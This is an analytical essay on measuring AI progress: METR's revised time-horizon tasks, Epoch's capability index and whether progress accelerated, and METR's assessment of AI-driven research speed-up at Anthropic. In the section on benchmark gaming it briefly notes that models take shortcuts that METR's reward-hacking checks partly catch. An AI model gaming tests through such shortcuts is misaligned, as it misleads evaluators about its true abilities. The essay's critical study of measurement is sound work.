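
In January 2026 METR revised the test. It added 73 tasks and removed 15, which brought the total to 228, and it changed the definition or the human time of 53 others. Many of the removed or altered tasks had confusing instructions, faulty scoring or an easy way to cheat. METR then tested 14 models again:

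| Model | Horizon on original tasks (minutes) | Horizon on revised tasks (minutes) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 version | 5.4 | 3.5 | −35% |
| GPT-4, November 2023 version | 8.5 | 3.6 | −57% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 60 | +7% |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | +29% |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | +11% |

Older models moved down the graph and newer ones moved up, so the trend line became steeper. The estimated doubling time for the period since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. METR described this as 20 per cent faster progress, but the yearly growth factor rose from 4.6 to 6.9. Over three years, the old rate gives about a 100-fold increase and the new rate about a 330-fold increase.

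Comparing the two models whose horizon estimates changed most gives an idea of how sensitive the slope is to the choice of tasks. GPT-5 came out 21 months after the second version of GPT-4 in the table. Its horizon was 16 times as long on the original tasks, which is a doubling every 5.2 months, and 59 times as long on the revised tasks, which is a doubling every 3.6 months.

METR's intervals for the two doubling times, 129 to 211 days and 107 to 161 days, overlap considerably. The overlap offers limited reassurance, because the intervals describe how much the result would vary with an entirely new set of tasks, and 155 of the 228 tasks came from the old set. METR thinks the added tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty, and says it had no rigid rule for choosing them. The revised suite is better, but the measured growth rate depends partly on which tasks happened to pass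 METR's quality checks.

METR also switched from its own testing software to Inspect, which the UK AI Security Institute developed. On the original tasks, the estimate for Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose from 122 minutes to 164 after the switch, while the estimate for o3 fell from 94 to 78. Much of that difference is chance variation between runs, and METR attributes only a small share of the overall revision to the new software. Gaps of 20 or 30 per cent between two models should therefore be given little weight.

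The revision more than doubled the number of tasks that take people at least eight hours, from 14 to 31. That made the estimates for the best models more precise. For Claude Opus 4.5, the upper end of the interval fell from 4.4 times the central estimate to 2.3 times. But METR had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 long tasks and estimated the rest.

### The tasks run out

The longer suite was adequate for only a few months. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, and Cotra doesn't take the central figure literally. The upper bound is more than 12 times the lower, a gap equal to about 16 months of progress at a doubling time of 131 days. Cotra, who works at METR, had expected in January that horizons would reach about 24 hours only at the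 end of the year.

The interval is so wide because finding the 50% point requires tasks on both sides of it. The suite contained 19 software engineering tasks that METR thought would take people more than eight hours. Claude Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time and four reliably. Few tasks remained that it always failed, so there was little evidence of where its success rate would drop, and much of the estimate depended on the assumed shape of the curve.

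The choice of statistical method therefore affected the newest points more than the old ones. In a March note, METR (2026) reported that it had corrected a mistake in its regularisation, the part of the fitting method that discourages extreme curves. The correction cut the horizons of recent models by up to 20 per cent and changed those of earlier models less. In May, when METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to the graph, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

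Making longer tasks is expensive. Timing two people on each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours of skilled work, even if everyone succeeded. The models also keep improving while this work is under way.

### The November 2026 update

METR published new results in November 2026, with longer tasks and some more open-ended ones. Kinniment and colleagues found that the best public models have horizons of up to 27 hours on the new tasks with checkable answers. Horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months. On METR's coding and optimisation tasks, the models usually did at least as well as the skilled people who attempted them.

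The new tasks dealt with the immediate problem, which was that the suite had been too easy. A 27-hour horizon is well above the level at which METR had called its earlier measurements unreliable, and the trend had not flattened.

The exact rate is harder to confirm. Going from one hour in March 2025 to 27 hours in November 2026 takes 4.8 doublings in 20 months, or one every 4.2 months. That is about 7× a year, compared with 10× for METR's fitted line. The comparison is rough, because the two horizons come from different sets of tasks and a line through two points ignores the models in between. But both rates are well above the 3.3× a year implied by the original seven-month doubling time.

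Models did less well on the open-ended tasks. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI systems. Its researchers scored the designs and considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. METR chose tasks like these because automating AI research would take judgement as well as coding ability.

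The difference may come from how developers train the models. Reinforcement learning has produced large gains in programming and mathematics, where a program can check each attempt and give the model clear feedback. It is harder to use when nobody can define success precisely or when results take months to appear, as when choosing a research direction. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who studies AI evaluation, told MIT Technology Review that the shortfall on open-ended tasks was unsurprising and welcomed METR's move towards measuring them.

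These results show how good the models are now but give little idea of how fast they are improving. The number of useful designs stays at zero whether the designs are hopeless or just short of the standard, like a score at the floor of a benchmark. Kinniment and colleagues report that models are also getting better at tasks that are hard to score, but this kind of work has no horizon, and the 3.6-month doubling time doesn't apply to it.

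### How good are the human times?

Every time horizon depends on estimates of how long the tasks take humans, and METR treats these times as exact. They are uncertain because few people attempted each task, some of those people failed, and on some tasks nobody succeeded. In late November, ErnestScribbler recalculated the horizons with this uncertainty included to test how much it matters.

Allowing for this uncertainty widened the intervals around the horizons by 14 per cent. Counting failed attempts raised the horizons by 28 to 47 per cent, because leaving them out makes tasks look shorter than they are, and so makes models look less capable. In the earlier example, the failed attempt is evidence that the task is harder than 64 minutes suggests, particularly if the person spent several hours on it before giving up.

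METR says its estimates probably overstate how long an expert would need in an ordinary job, because the people it times don't know the material. This error would work in the opposite direction from the previous one, but nobody has shown that the two cancel out.

ErnestScribbler tested the effect of a systematic error in the human times as large as the typical difference between one person and another. Such an error could make the horizons wrong by a factor of 2.3, but it barely changed the doubling time. A factor of 2.3 is 1.2 doublings, or a little over four months at the current rate. Someone who wants to know when models will reach a given horizon can therefore tolerate quite large errors in the human times, provided that the errors are about the same for short tasks and long ones.

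That condition is the weak point, because newer models' horizons depend mostly on long tasks, and an error that grows with task length would change the slope. Suppose horizons appear to rise from 1 hour to 16 in 16 months, doubling every four months. If the 16-hour tasks actually take people 8 hours, and the 1-hour tasks are correct, the horizon has doubled three times instead of four, and the doubling time is 5.3 months. When METR revised the suite in January, 26 of its 31 longest tasks had estimated times, so an error of this kind could easily have gone unnoticed.

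ErnestScribbler could not test for bias from stronger people doing the harder tasks. That bias would have the opposite effect, making newer models' horizons too low, so real growth would be faster than the graph shows. METR says the people it hires for software tasks are more experienced than those it hires for machine learning and cybersecurity. METR would have to publish who did which tasks before anyone could measure the effect.

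Even accurate times may be an imperfect measure of difficulty for AI. Nguyen and Fithian recalculated the horizons of 26 AI systems, using a flexible curve to relate human time to difficulty instead of METR's straight line. Their curve predicted withheld results better, and it implies that multiplying a task's length by a given factor does not always add the same amount of difficulty for AI. They recommend publishing each horizon with plots that show how closely length and difficulty match, especially as METR and others add longer tasks.

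### Few tasks in the middle

For much of 2025 the best models had horizons of one to four hours, and the original suite had few tasks of that length. *How to game the METR plot*, another critical post, counts only six tasks between two and four hours long, most of them from cybersecurity contests. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved none of them. The post suggests that task length may have had little to do with this, because AI companies were then wary of teaching models hacking skills that people could misuse.

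If so, a company could have raised its model's horizon a good deal by training it on security contests, without making it any better at long tasks in general. METR's public documentation describes the topic of each task, so a developer would know which topics to train on. The post gives reasons to think this would work, but no evidence that any developer did it.

METR has some protection against this. Many of its tasks are private, it requires whoever runs the model for a test to keep no copies of the data, and its checks for reward hacking catch some shortcuts. But a developer can still train on similar tasks, which would be an ordinary way to improve a commercial coding model. The larger suite helps more, because each type of task has less influence on the result. In the example with five tasks, two lucky runs raised the horizon by about three quarters. With 228 tasks, two lucky runs would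 hardly matter unless they were on the few long tasks near the horizon of the best models.

### Unrealistic tasks and trends in other fields

These details matter more than they would for most benchmarks because people use this one to predict the future of AI. The magazine Transformer notes that the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has called it the best benchmark available for extrapolating to very capable AI. The magazine criticizes such conclusions for extending far beyond the benchmark's tasks, which are much tidier than real work.

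METR largely accepts that its tasks are tidy. For the original study, it rated every task on 16 kinds of "messiness" common in real work and found that models did worse on the messier tasks. In later research, METR had people judge the overall quality of the models' work instead of relying on automatic checks, and the models scored substantially lower. Code can pass its tests and still need a lot of work before it is usable.

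METR defends the trend by pointing out that it found similar exponential growth in other fields, although the horizons were longer in some and shorter in others. If tidy software tasks had created the trend, we would not expect to see it in those fields.

The critic in Transformer replied that these other benchmarks are not independent evidence, because many of their task lengths are guesses by the people who labelled the tasks, the tasks are just as unrealistic, and AI companies train heavily for all of them. If the benchmarks share the same faults, their agreement is much weaker evidence than it seems.

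The critic is right about independence, but the three faults don't affect the growth rate equally. Unrealistic tasks make horizons too long for every model, which alone would leave the slope unchanged. Guessed times would distort the slope if people overestimated long tasks more than short ones. Training for benchmarks is the most serious problem, because it can inflate new models' scores by more each year. This could have a large effect on the doubling time, and the reanalyses of human times can't detect it because they use the models' results unchanged.

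When METR introduced longer and less familiar tasks, Kinniment and colleagues measured horizons above the range of the old suite. Horizons should have dropped if models had mainly learned the particular tasks in that suite, so memorised tasks are unlikely to explain much of the trend. This doesn't rule out that models are improving faster on checkable software tasks in general than on other work, and the results on designing evaluations suggest that they may be.

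### When one person's time stops making sense

Longer horizons also raise a problem with the unit. Cotra points out that nobody can usefully divide a one-hour debugging task among several people, because each step depends on what the last one revealed. An eight-hour task, such as writing a simple browser game, is a little easier to divide, but its parts still constantly affect one another. Teams routinely split up projects that would take one person a month, and nearly always split up those that would take one person years.

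A month-long software project may be closer to a collection of shorter tasks than to a single long one. METR's definition excludes work that people can trivially split up, but this rule is harder to apply to longer tasks. Cotra thinks few tasks are single year-long tasks in the way that fixing a simple bug is a single hour-long task. One candidate is a mathematician's long struggle with a hard conjecture.

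If large projects could always be divided neatly into smaller tasks, the time horizon would at some point stop limiting what agents could do. Agents that could reliably do 80-hour tasks could complete a project of any size, with some planning and dividing the work while others did the pieces. A graph showing horizons rising from 80 hours to 800 would then overstate how much had changed, because agents could already complete 800-hour projects by working together.

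Cotra doubts that this would work completely. People on a project benefit from understanding all of it, and dividing a six-month project so well that nobody needs that understanding might take two months. But agents are cheaper and more patient, so they could write far more documentation and keep far more detailed records than a human team would.

There is some evidence that very long projects can be easier for AI agents than their length suggests. By early 2026, when the best measured horizon was about 12 hours, agents had written a C compiler and converted a large computer game to a new programming language, each of which would take a person weeks or months. The results were imperfect, but the goals were unusually precise, and Cotra estimates that agents already had horizons of more than 100 hours on such work. A model's horizon can thus differ by a factor of about ten between two kinds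 of software task, depending on how precise the goal is.

One of Cotra's colleagues has proposed measuring a task's difficulty by the calendar time a large team would need. A project that takes one person a year but takes a team two weeks would count as a two-week task, while a problem that no team could solve faster would keep its full length. Team times would be even harder to measure than individual ones, because METR would have to hire a whole team for every attempt.

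## Whether AI progress has sped up

Progress speeds up when a trend's growth rate rises. On the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) that means gaining more points a year, and on METR's graph it means a shorter doubling time. Analysts have reported two such changes. One happened in 2024 and appears in public test scores. The other began in late 2025 and is clearest at Anthropic, which has kept some of the evidence for it secret.

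### The break in 2024

Using data up to December 2025, Epoch AI found that the best ECI score rose by 8.3 points a year until 8 April 2024 and by 15.5 points a year afterwards. It chose that date by fitting two connected straight lines to the scores, trying 5,000 dates for the break between them, and keeping the one with the smallest squared errors. The second line is 1.85 times as steep as the first, with a 90% interval of 1.3 to 3.1. METR's time horizons showed a similar change, with growth speeding up by 40% in October 2024.

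A bent line always fits at least as well as a straight one, because it has more parameters to adjust. Epoch AI therefore compared them using two criteria that penalise extra parameters. The first favoured the bent line by 13.5 to 1 and the second by 5.7 to 1. When Epoch AI resampled the data 2,000 times, the bent line scored better 90 per cent of the time on the first criterion and about 80 per cent on the second.

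The pace before the break is less certain than the pace after it, because only six of the 17 record-setting models came out before the break and the three oldest have intervals about 27 to 33 points wide. Epoch AI also compared the bent line only with a straight one, so a gradually steepening curve might have fitted just as well.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), published in April, tested gradual curves too. It compared eight candidates, where t is time in years and the other letters are numbers that the fit has to find:

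| Curve | Formula | Pace of progress |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | a + bt | Constant |
| Two separate lines | One for reasoning models, one for the rest | Constant within each group |
| Bent line | One line, or two that meet at a break | Changes at most once |
| Log-augmented line | a + t(b + c ln t) | Rises ever more slowly |
| Quadratic | a + bt + ct² | Rises by the same amount every year |
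| Power law | a + b(t + t₀)ᵖ, with p above 1 | Keeps rising |
| Exponential | a + beᶜᵗ | Rises by the same factor every year |
| Hyperbola | a + b / (t₀ − t) | Becomes infinite at date t₀ |

Epoch AI fitted these curves to four measures of capability: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon, an index it built from mathematics tests, and another it built from WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks. Because the time horizon is on a logarithmic scale, a straight line means that its doubling time is constant, and an exponential means that its doubling time keeps shrinking.

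A flexible curve can match old data closely and still predict badly, so Epoch AI tested the curves on data they had not been fitted to. For the ECI, it fitted each curve to models released up to June 2024 and measured the curve's prediction error over the next six months. It then added the next model, refitted the curves, and repeated this to the end of the series. It chose the six-month period in advance as the main test and also checked shorter and longer periods.

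Three of the four measures had sped up. The pair of separate lines fit those three best overall, with reasoning models starting higher and then improving about two to three times as fast as other models. However, several of the steepening curves fit individual measures nearly as well. The two straight lines imply that progress will continue at its current rate, whereas an exponential or a hyperbola implies that it will keep speeding up. Epoch AI found that the line for reasoning models was still straight in its data of 1 September 2026, although Claude Fable 5.2 reached the top of the predicted range in November.

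The pair of lines also had the advantage of hindsight, which testing on later data can't remove. Epoch AI put the pair on the list in 2026, knowing that reasoning models had turned out to be important, but nobody choosing curves in June 2024 would have thought of it.

More frequent releases can make progress appear to speed up when it hasn't. Suppose the capability of the best existing model grows by 10 points a year. If companies release a record-setting model once a year, the public record stays flat for a year and then jumps, so it averages 5 points below a line joining the records. If they release one every month, the average gap is only 0.4 points. Switching from yearly to monthly releases would therefore add 4.6 points to the apparent rise.

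To deal with this, Epoch AI prepared the data in four ways: only record-setting models; only the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind; the record on each day; and a daily record that rises smoothly from one record-setting model to the next. The smooth version removes the false speed-up in the example. The main conclusions were the same in all four.

WeirdML was the measure on which progress had not sped up, and a single straight line predicted its scores best. Its tasks give a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that developers have not focused recent training on working under such limits. But the data cover only about a year before reasoning models, so a real change in pace could have gone undetected.

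The other three measures mostly test programming and mathematics. Developers have trained their models heavily in these fields, where programs can check answers. The study is therefore good evidence that AI improved faster at this kind of work after 2024, but weak evidence about other kinds.

### What could have caused it

The April 2024 date is earlier than the first reasoning models, which came out that September, and even the 90% interval for the break ends in August. This is probably because Epoch AI's first method forced the two lines to meet, so it could not represent a sudden jump. In the Epoch AI data from September 2026, the reasoning line starts 4.7 points above the other line and rises 7.8 points a year faster. Extended backwards, the lines cross 4.7 / 7.8 = 0.6 years before the first reasoning models, in early February 2024. A jump in September followed by faster growth can therefore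 look like a bend several months earlier.

Part of the break may also have been a recovery from a lull. The record had barely moved in the year after GPT-4, and models without reasoning were already gaining about 11 points a year from February 2024. Starting the fast period just after the lull makes the change look larger.

Reasoning models also arrived together with other changes. Epoch AI notes that within a few months developers began using more compute for each answer, relying more on reinforcement learning, and training models to write out their reasoning. The graphs can't separate the effects of these changes. AI assistance with research is unlikely to have caused any speedup, because coding agents that could help researchers substantially came out more than a year later.

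A new training method can also produce a temporary burst of progress while it is still cheap to expand, as reinforcement learning was at first. Nearly two years after the first reasoning models, growth in the ECI had not slowed. Some sceptics expect the gains to slow once reinforcement learning becomes expensive to expand, which is plausible.

### Whether equal steps mean equal progress

All of these tests depend on the assumption that equal steps anywhere on the scale represent equal amounts of progress. In August 2026 a critic of the graphs argued that this assumption is false, and that questions such as "has AI sped up?" can't be answered from the available data.

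AI progress has sped up if the gain in one year is larger than the gain in an earlier one, so we have to be able to compare the sizes of gains. That requires an interval scale, such as kilograms, on which equal steps always stand for equal amounts of the thing measured. The Mohs scale of mineral hardness ranks minerals in the right order, but it can't be used to compare the gaps between them because its steps are unequal. Topaz scores 8, corundum 9 and diamond 10, yet direct measurement shows that corundum is about twice as hard as topaz, and diamond about four times as hard as corundum.

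According to the critic, benchmarks are like the Mohs scale. A model that scores 60 per cent is probably better than one that scores 40, but it isn't 50 per cent better at the subject. We also don't know whether going from 40 to 60 is a larger improvement than going from 60 to 80.

The ECI puts numbers on the gaps, but those numbers depend on an assumed formula, σ(α(C − D)). The formula uses the same S-shaped curve σ for every benchmark, and the curve determines how much capability separates a score of 50 per cent from one of 88. If we replaced each capability C with K = 2^(C/10), did the same for each difficulty D, and rewrote the formula to match, every predicted score would stay the same. But a steady rise of 14 points a year would become a doubling every 8.6 months, so the same models and scores could appear as a straight line or as exponential growth.

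The bend can disappear in the same way. The ECI record was about 127 when the break occurred, and the slope was 8.3 before it and 15.5 after. If we count every point above 127 as 0.54 of a point, the trend becomes a single straight line. We can't tell from the benchmark scores alone which version has the true spacing.

A supporter of the ECI could reply that the spacing isn't arbitrary if one S-shaped curve fits every benchmark, since such a fit would be surprising if the scale had no meaning. The critic answers that the benchmarks follow the curve only approximately, and that even a perfect fit would only establish a scale for answering benchmark questions, which could still relate unevenly to general ability.

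### The ECI and the METR graph compared

The ECI graph suggests steady improvement, while METR's time horizons rise ever more steeply when plotted on a linear axis. The critic argues that the two graphs show nearly the same trend on different axes. METR's formula has the same form as the ECI's, with the logarithm of the time horizon in place of capability. All the models attempt the same tasks, so the share of tasks a model completes almost determines its horizon. Each extra 6 percentage points corresponds to roughly one doubling of the horizon, so a steady rise in the share completed means exponential growth in the horizon.

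The two measures also agree for individual models. In the data Epoch AI used for its first study, GPT-5 scores 24.2 points higher than the original GPT-4 on the ECI, and its horizon is about 26 times as long, or 4.7 doublings. One doubling of the horizon corresponds to about 5 ECI points in this case.

The size of a step between two models depends on the choice of axis. METR estimated time horizons of 293 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 (its January estimate was 320) and 719 minutes for Claude Opus 4.6. If capability is proportional to the horizon, this step added 426 minutes, more than all previous progress in AI. On a logarithmic scale, the same step is 1.3 doublings. GPT-2's horizon was about 0.04 minutes, so progress from GPT-2 to Claude Opus 4.5 was nearly 13 doublings, about ten times as much as the latest step.

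If capability were proportional to the horizon, a minor version of Claude would have been a bigger advance than everything since the first computers. Few people would accept that, and the critic takes this as evidence that capability is not proportional to the horizon. METR's usual logarithmic axis avoids this result, but the graph then shows steady progress until 2024 and somewhat faster progress afterwards, much like the ECI.

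One defence of the horizon is that hours are a real unit, unlike ECI points. The critic replies that the time people need rises steeply as a task gets harder for them. A skilled person may take a few minutes to do something that takes a beginner all week. METR's engineers did some tasks from their own codebase about ten times as fast as the people METR had hired, but that doesn't mean they were ten times as able. Exponential growth in task length could therefore partly reflect how people slow down on hard tasks.

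The right scale depends on the question. An employer who pays by the hour might reasonably care about hours, while someone asking how intelligent a model is might prefer the logarithm of hours. The claim that horizons now double every 3.6 months instead of every seven is about horizons, so it can be true whatever the best scale for capability is. The interval-scale argument applies to the further claim that AI as a whole is improving twice as fast.

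### Did new tests bend both graphs?

The ECI and the METR graph both bend in 2024, which seems significant even if the scale is uncertain. The critic proposes that both bends were caused by harder tests, which separate similar models more sharply.

Many new benchmarks appeared from 2024 on, mostly in mathematics, programming and multi-step reasoning. On average, their slopes in the ECI formula are about 1.5 times those of older benchmarks. Reasoning models are strongest in these subjects, so the new benchmarks may have changed what the ECI measures.

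Suppose, as a simplified example, that models gain 16 points in reasoning and 4 in general knowledge every year. An index that weights the two abilities equally rises by 10 points a year. If new tests change the weights to 90 per cent reasoning and 10 per cent knowledge, the index rises by 14.8 points a year. The graph then shows progress speeding up by almost half, although the models are improving at the same rates as before.

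METR's original task set also combines two kinds of task. Roughly the easiest quarter are very short single actions, and most of the rest are longer tasks that need many correct steps in a row. A small gain in the reliability of each step makes a model much more likely to finish a long task, so the longer tasks probably separate models more sharply. The trend bends at about the point where models have finished the short tasks and are progressing through the long ones. Because METR fits one curve to both kinds, succeeding on more short tasks can lower a model's estimated horizon. Claude Opus 4.6's estimate would have been about 25 per cent lower if it had succeeded on all the short tasks that it failed.

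If this explanation is right, the two graphs share a fault, so neither confirms the other. Epoch AI's other two measures give some indication of whether the explanation is right.

WeirdML fits the explanation well because it is a single benchmark whose tasks stayed much the same, it separates models less sharply than most, and the slope of its trend did not change. It fits Epoch AI's explanation equally well, since developers have not trained models for WeirdML's unusual limits. WeirdML has only a year of earlier data, so it can't be used to tell which explanation is right.

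The mathematics index is more of a problem for the critic. It combines one older test with several newer ones that have higher slopes, and the critic thinks its bend may be smaller than the ECI's, as the explanation would predict. However, Epoch AI estimated a separate slope for every question in this index and for every benchmark in the ECI, so the formula already allows for sharper tests in both cases. Sharper tests can therefore bend the trend only if the assumed curve has the wrong shape or if the new tests measure a different mix of abilities.

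METR's graph is more easily distorted by its mix of tasks, because METR fits a single slope to each model's results on short and long tasks together. In METR's original study, a trend fitted only to the longer family of tasks was steeper than the overall trend, so the short tasks probably flattened the early part of the graph.

In the discussion, one reader asked how to test the criticism. The critic had said that using a different curve for all the benchmarks would make little difference, because models' ECI scores correlate at about 0.97 with their simple ranks. The explanation for 2024 depends on a stronger claim, that different benchmarks follow curves of different shapes. An analyst could test this by letting the shapes vary within reason, refitting the index, and seeing how much of the bend remains, but nobody seems to have published such a test. Another reader pointed out that models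 which do well on one benchmark tend to do well on the others. This is good evidence that the index measures something general, but it supports the order of the models more than the distances between them.

The explanation is therefore plausible but unproven. It is a reason to doubt the exact size of the 2024 speed-up, particularly in METR's data, and not to treat the two graphs as fully independent evidence.

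### What order and dates can show

Even if we trust capability scores only to rank models, we can still measure the time between their releases, because dates form an interval scale. In Epoch AI's data, no model without reasoning matched o1-mini, the better of the first two reasoning models, until GPT-4.5 came out five and a half months later. The full o1 model, which came out two months before GPT-4.5, ranked above it. Stretching or squeezing the capability scale can't change these rankings or the time between releases.

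This is good evidence that reasoning models were an advance over the models developers would otherwise have released, at least on the abilities that benchmarks test. A different mix of tests could change the models' ranking, but the 90% intervals for o1 and GPT-4.5 don't overlap.

We can infer much less about pace from the order of models. If every model after 2024 had improved on the previous one by twice as much, the order would be the same. Counting new records doesn't help either, because a company can split one big improvement into ten small releases.

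Revenue avoids the problem of units, because a dollar is the same size at every point on the graph. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculates that the combined revenue of frontier AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2× in 2024, 4.7× in 2025, and at an annual rate of 8× in the part of 2026 he covers. The combined rate can rise even if no company starts growing faster, because OpenAI had been growing at 3–4× a year and Anthropic at 10×, and Anthropic had become a larger part of the total.

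That change alone can make the total grow faster. Suppose one company earns $90 million and grows 3.5× a year, and another earns $10 million and grows 10× a year. Their combined revenue grows 4.2× in the first year, 5.1× in the second and 6.6× in the third, though each company's own growth rate stays the same. Revenue also depends on prices, products and customers' habits, so it is a better measure of how much AI is worth to buyers than of how quickly models improve.

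### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The second reported speed-up is more recent, and it would be more important because AI itself may be causing it. From August to October 2026, a small METR team examined whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the team spent 11 weeks on the study, interviewed about 15 employees, and reviewed data on unreleased models, training compute, staffing and staff surveys. Anthropic did not pay METR but gave it free use of its models for the work.

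Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's conclusion that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times. The comparison period begins at about the time the ECI started rising faster in 2024, so this speed-up is in addition to that one.

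The main public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's version of the ECI, which includes models the company had not released. Its slope since October 2025 is 1.9 times the earlier slope, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses give ratios from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the ratio fell to 1.4.

METR offers two possible reasons for the lower figure. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later gains, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models. The public ECI suggests a third. In this rough comparison, which uses only the first and last model of each period, the changeover is in November 2025:

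| Best model from | Points per year before | Points per year after | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 13.5 | 25.1 | 1.9 |
| Any developer | 15.4 | 21.5 | 1.4 |

Both rows start with Claude 3 Opus, at 126.5 in February 2024, and end with Claude Fable 5.2, at 174 in November 2026. In November 2025, Anthropic's best model was at 150.0, behind Google's Gemini 3 Pro at 153.1. Anthropic then took the lead, so its ratio is higher partly because it was catching up, which a company can do without the whole field speeding up.

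The agreement with METR's figures is encouraging but partly luck. The final score dates from after the ECI's November revision, when GPT-6 Astra's score rose three points. If the revision also added three points to Claude Fable 5.2's score, the ratios would be 1.6 and 1.2.

METR's ratio also depends on equal steps on the index representing equal progress. The join between older tests and reasoning tests in 2024 matters less here because it is near the start of the comparison period. But if tests added to Anthropic's index since then favour its newest models, they could have caused the same kind of distortion again.

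### One large model or a faster pace?

Before METR's assessment, the evidence for a recent speed-up depended heavily on Claude Mythos Preview. Mythos scored 5.8 points above the earlier trend on Anthropic's index, which had been rising 13.6 points a year, so it was about five months ahead. Claude Opus 4.7, released soon afterwards, was only about one point above the trend. Some outsiders concluded that Mythos was simply a larger model trained with unusually high compute, and that later models would return to the old pace.

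Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, agrees that public models alone could support this account. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its successors.) The unreleased models are evidence against it, because they continued to rise instead of returning to the old line. Adding the most recent of them raised the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 to 1.9. METR had access to Anthropic's data on training compute and is confident that faster growth in compute does not explain the change.

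METR's estimate of AI's own contribution is much more tentative. It thinks AI probably accounts for most of the current speed-up, perhaps 80 per cent. If the pace has doubled, AI would have added 80 per cent of the old pace and everything else 20 per cent. METR thinks other factors probably mattered more in late 2025, when the speed-up began.

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) calculates how much AI would have to help researchers to have this effect. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment. The calculation treats capability as effective compute, and compute is assumed to keep growing at its old rate. If training compute and efficiency each supply half of the usual growth on a logarithmic scale, efficiency has to improve three times as fast to double the overall growth rate, since 0.5 + 0.5 × 3 = 2. If compute supplies only a third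 of the growth, efficiency has to improve 2.5 times as fast.

Researchers also need compute to test their ideas. In a simple model where labour and experiments matter equally, the rate of discovery is proportional to √(labour × experiments). With no extra experiments, tripling the rate takes nine times the labour. Because the size of the speed-up and AI's share of it are uncertain, Cotra gives a range of 4 to 9 times the labour. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, which raises the current requirement to perhaps 10 times. Anthropic's staff informally report that internal models make them about 12 times as productive.

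The two numbers are similar, but this is weak confirmation because the calculated one depends on a very simple model and people are not reliable judges of their own productivity. The calculation is more useful for showing how much METR's estimate implies. Anyone who finds it implausible that AI makes Anthropic's researchers about ten times as productive has a reason to doubt either that the pace of progress has doubled or that AI is the main cause.

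### The redacted evidence

Readers can't check much of the reasoning behind these conclusions. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said this information could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions, and it described which important evidence was missing.

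Mowshowitz infers that the full case for acceleration is stronger than the public version. That may be true, since METR saw the redacted evidence and still concluded that the pace had about doubled. But METR also says that much of this evidence could plausibly be interpreted in several ways, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were uncertain how to read it. Without the evidence, outsiders can't tell whether they would have weighed it the same way. The redactions affect the estimate of AI's share most, because the published index can show that scores rose faster but not why.

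Anthropic's statements are broadly consistent with METR's. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic told the public in August that AI had sped up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version of the same document, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and said that exceeding two seemed plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators.

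The difference between 1.97 and 2 matters only because Anthropic's safety policy uses a doubling as a threshold. The company has to respond when progress reaches twice the fastest rate sustained before AI contributed much and AI is plausibly the reason. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold in July, though it agrees that catastrophic risk from those models was low. The best public measure has an interval of 1.5 to 2.8, so nobody can say exactly when progress passed a factor of two.

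### Google DeepMind's account of its own pace

Google DeepMind, by contrast, initially reported no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, even though AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (October 2026). Its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, and about 88 per cent of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, had scored above the trend, but the company attributed this to more compute and greater investment in the organisation.

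The next month Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior leader at the laboratory, gave AI much more credit. In an interview covered in The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (November 2026), he called recursive self-improvement a major factor in recent gains.

Both statements can be true. Ideas for improving AI become harder to find, so a laboratory may need more and more help from AI just to keep its old pace. AI would then be a major factor in progress even if progress did not accelerate. Kavukcuoglu may also have been referring to the most recent models, which the October index might not have covered.

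The October report is better evidence about pace than faster releases are, because it refers to a measured trend, although outsiders can't examine the internal index. A company can release models more often while each one improves by less. The difference from Anthropic could be real, because the two companies may use AI in research to different degrees. It could also come from their indices, which are built from different tests and have no common unit.

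## Benchmark trends compared with AI at work

OpenAI and Google have begun to publish how well AI agents do the work their own researchers give them. Based on these figures, people can rely on agents only for much shorter tasks than the benchmark trends imply. But AI has improved about as fast on paid freelance projects as on the hardest mathematics tests.

### OpenAI's internal research tasks

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) describes how the company measures its agents' success. An AI classifier judges whether the agent did what the researcher asked in each session, and OpenAI leaves out sessions whose outcome is uncertain. The length of a task is an estimate of how long a person would need for it.

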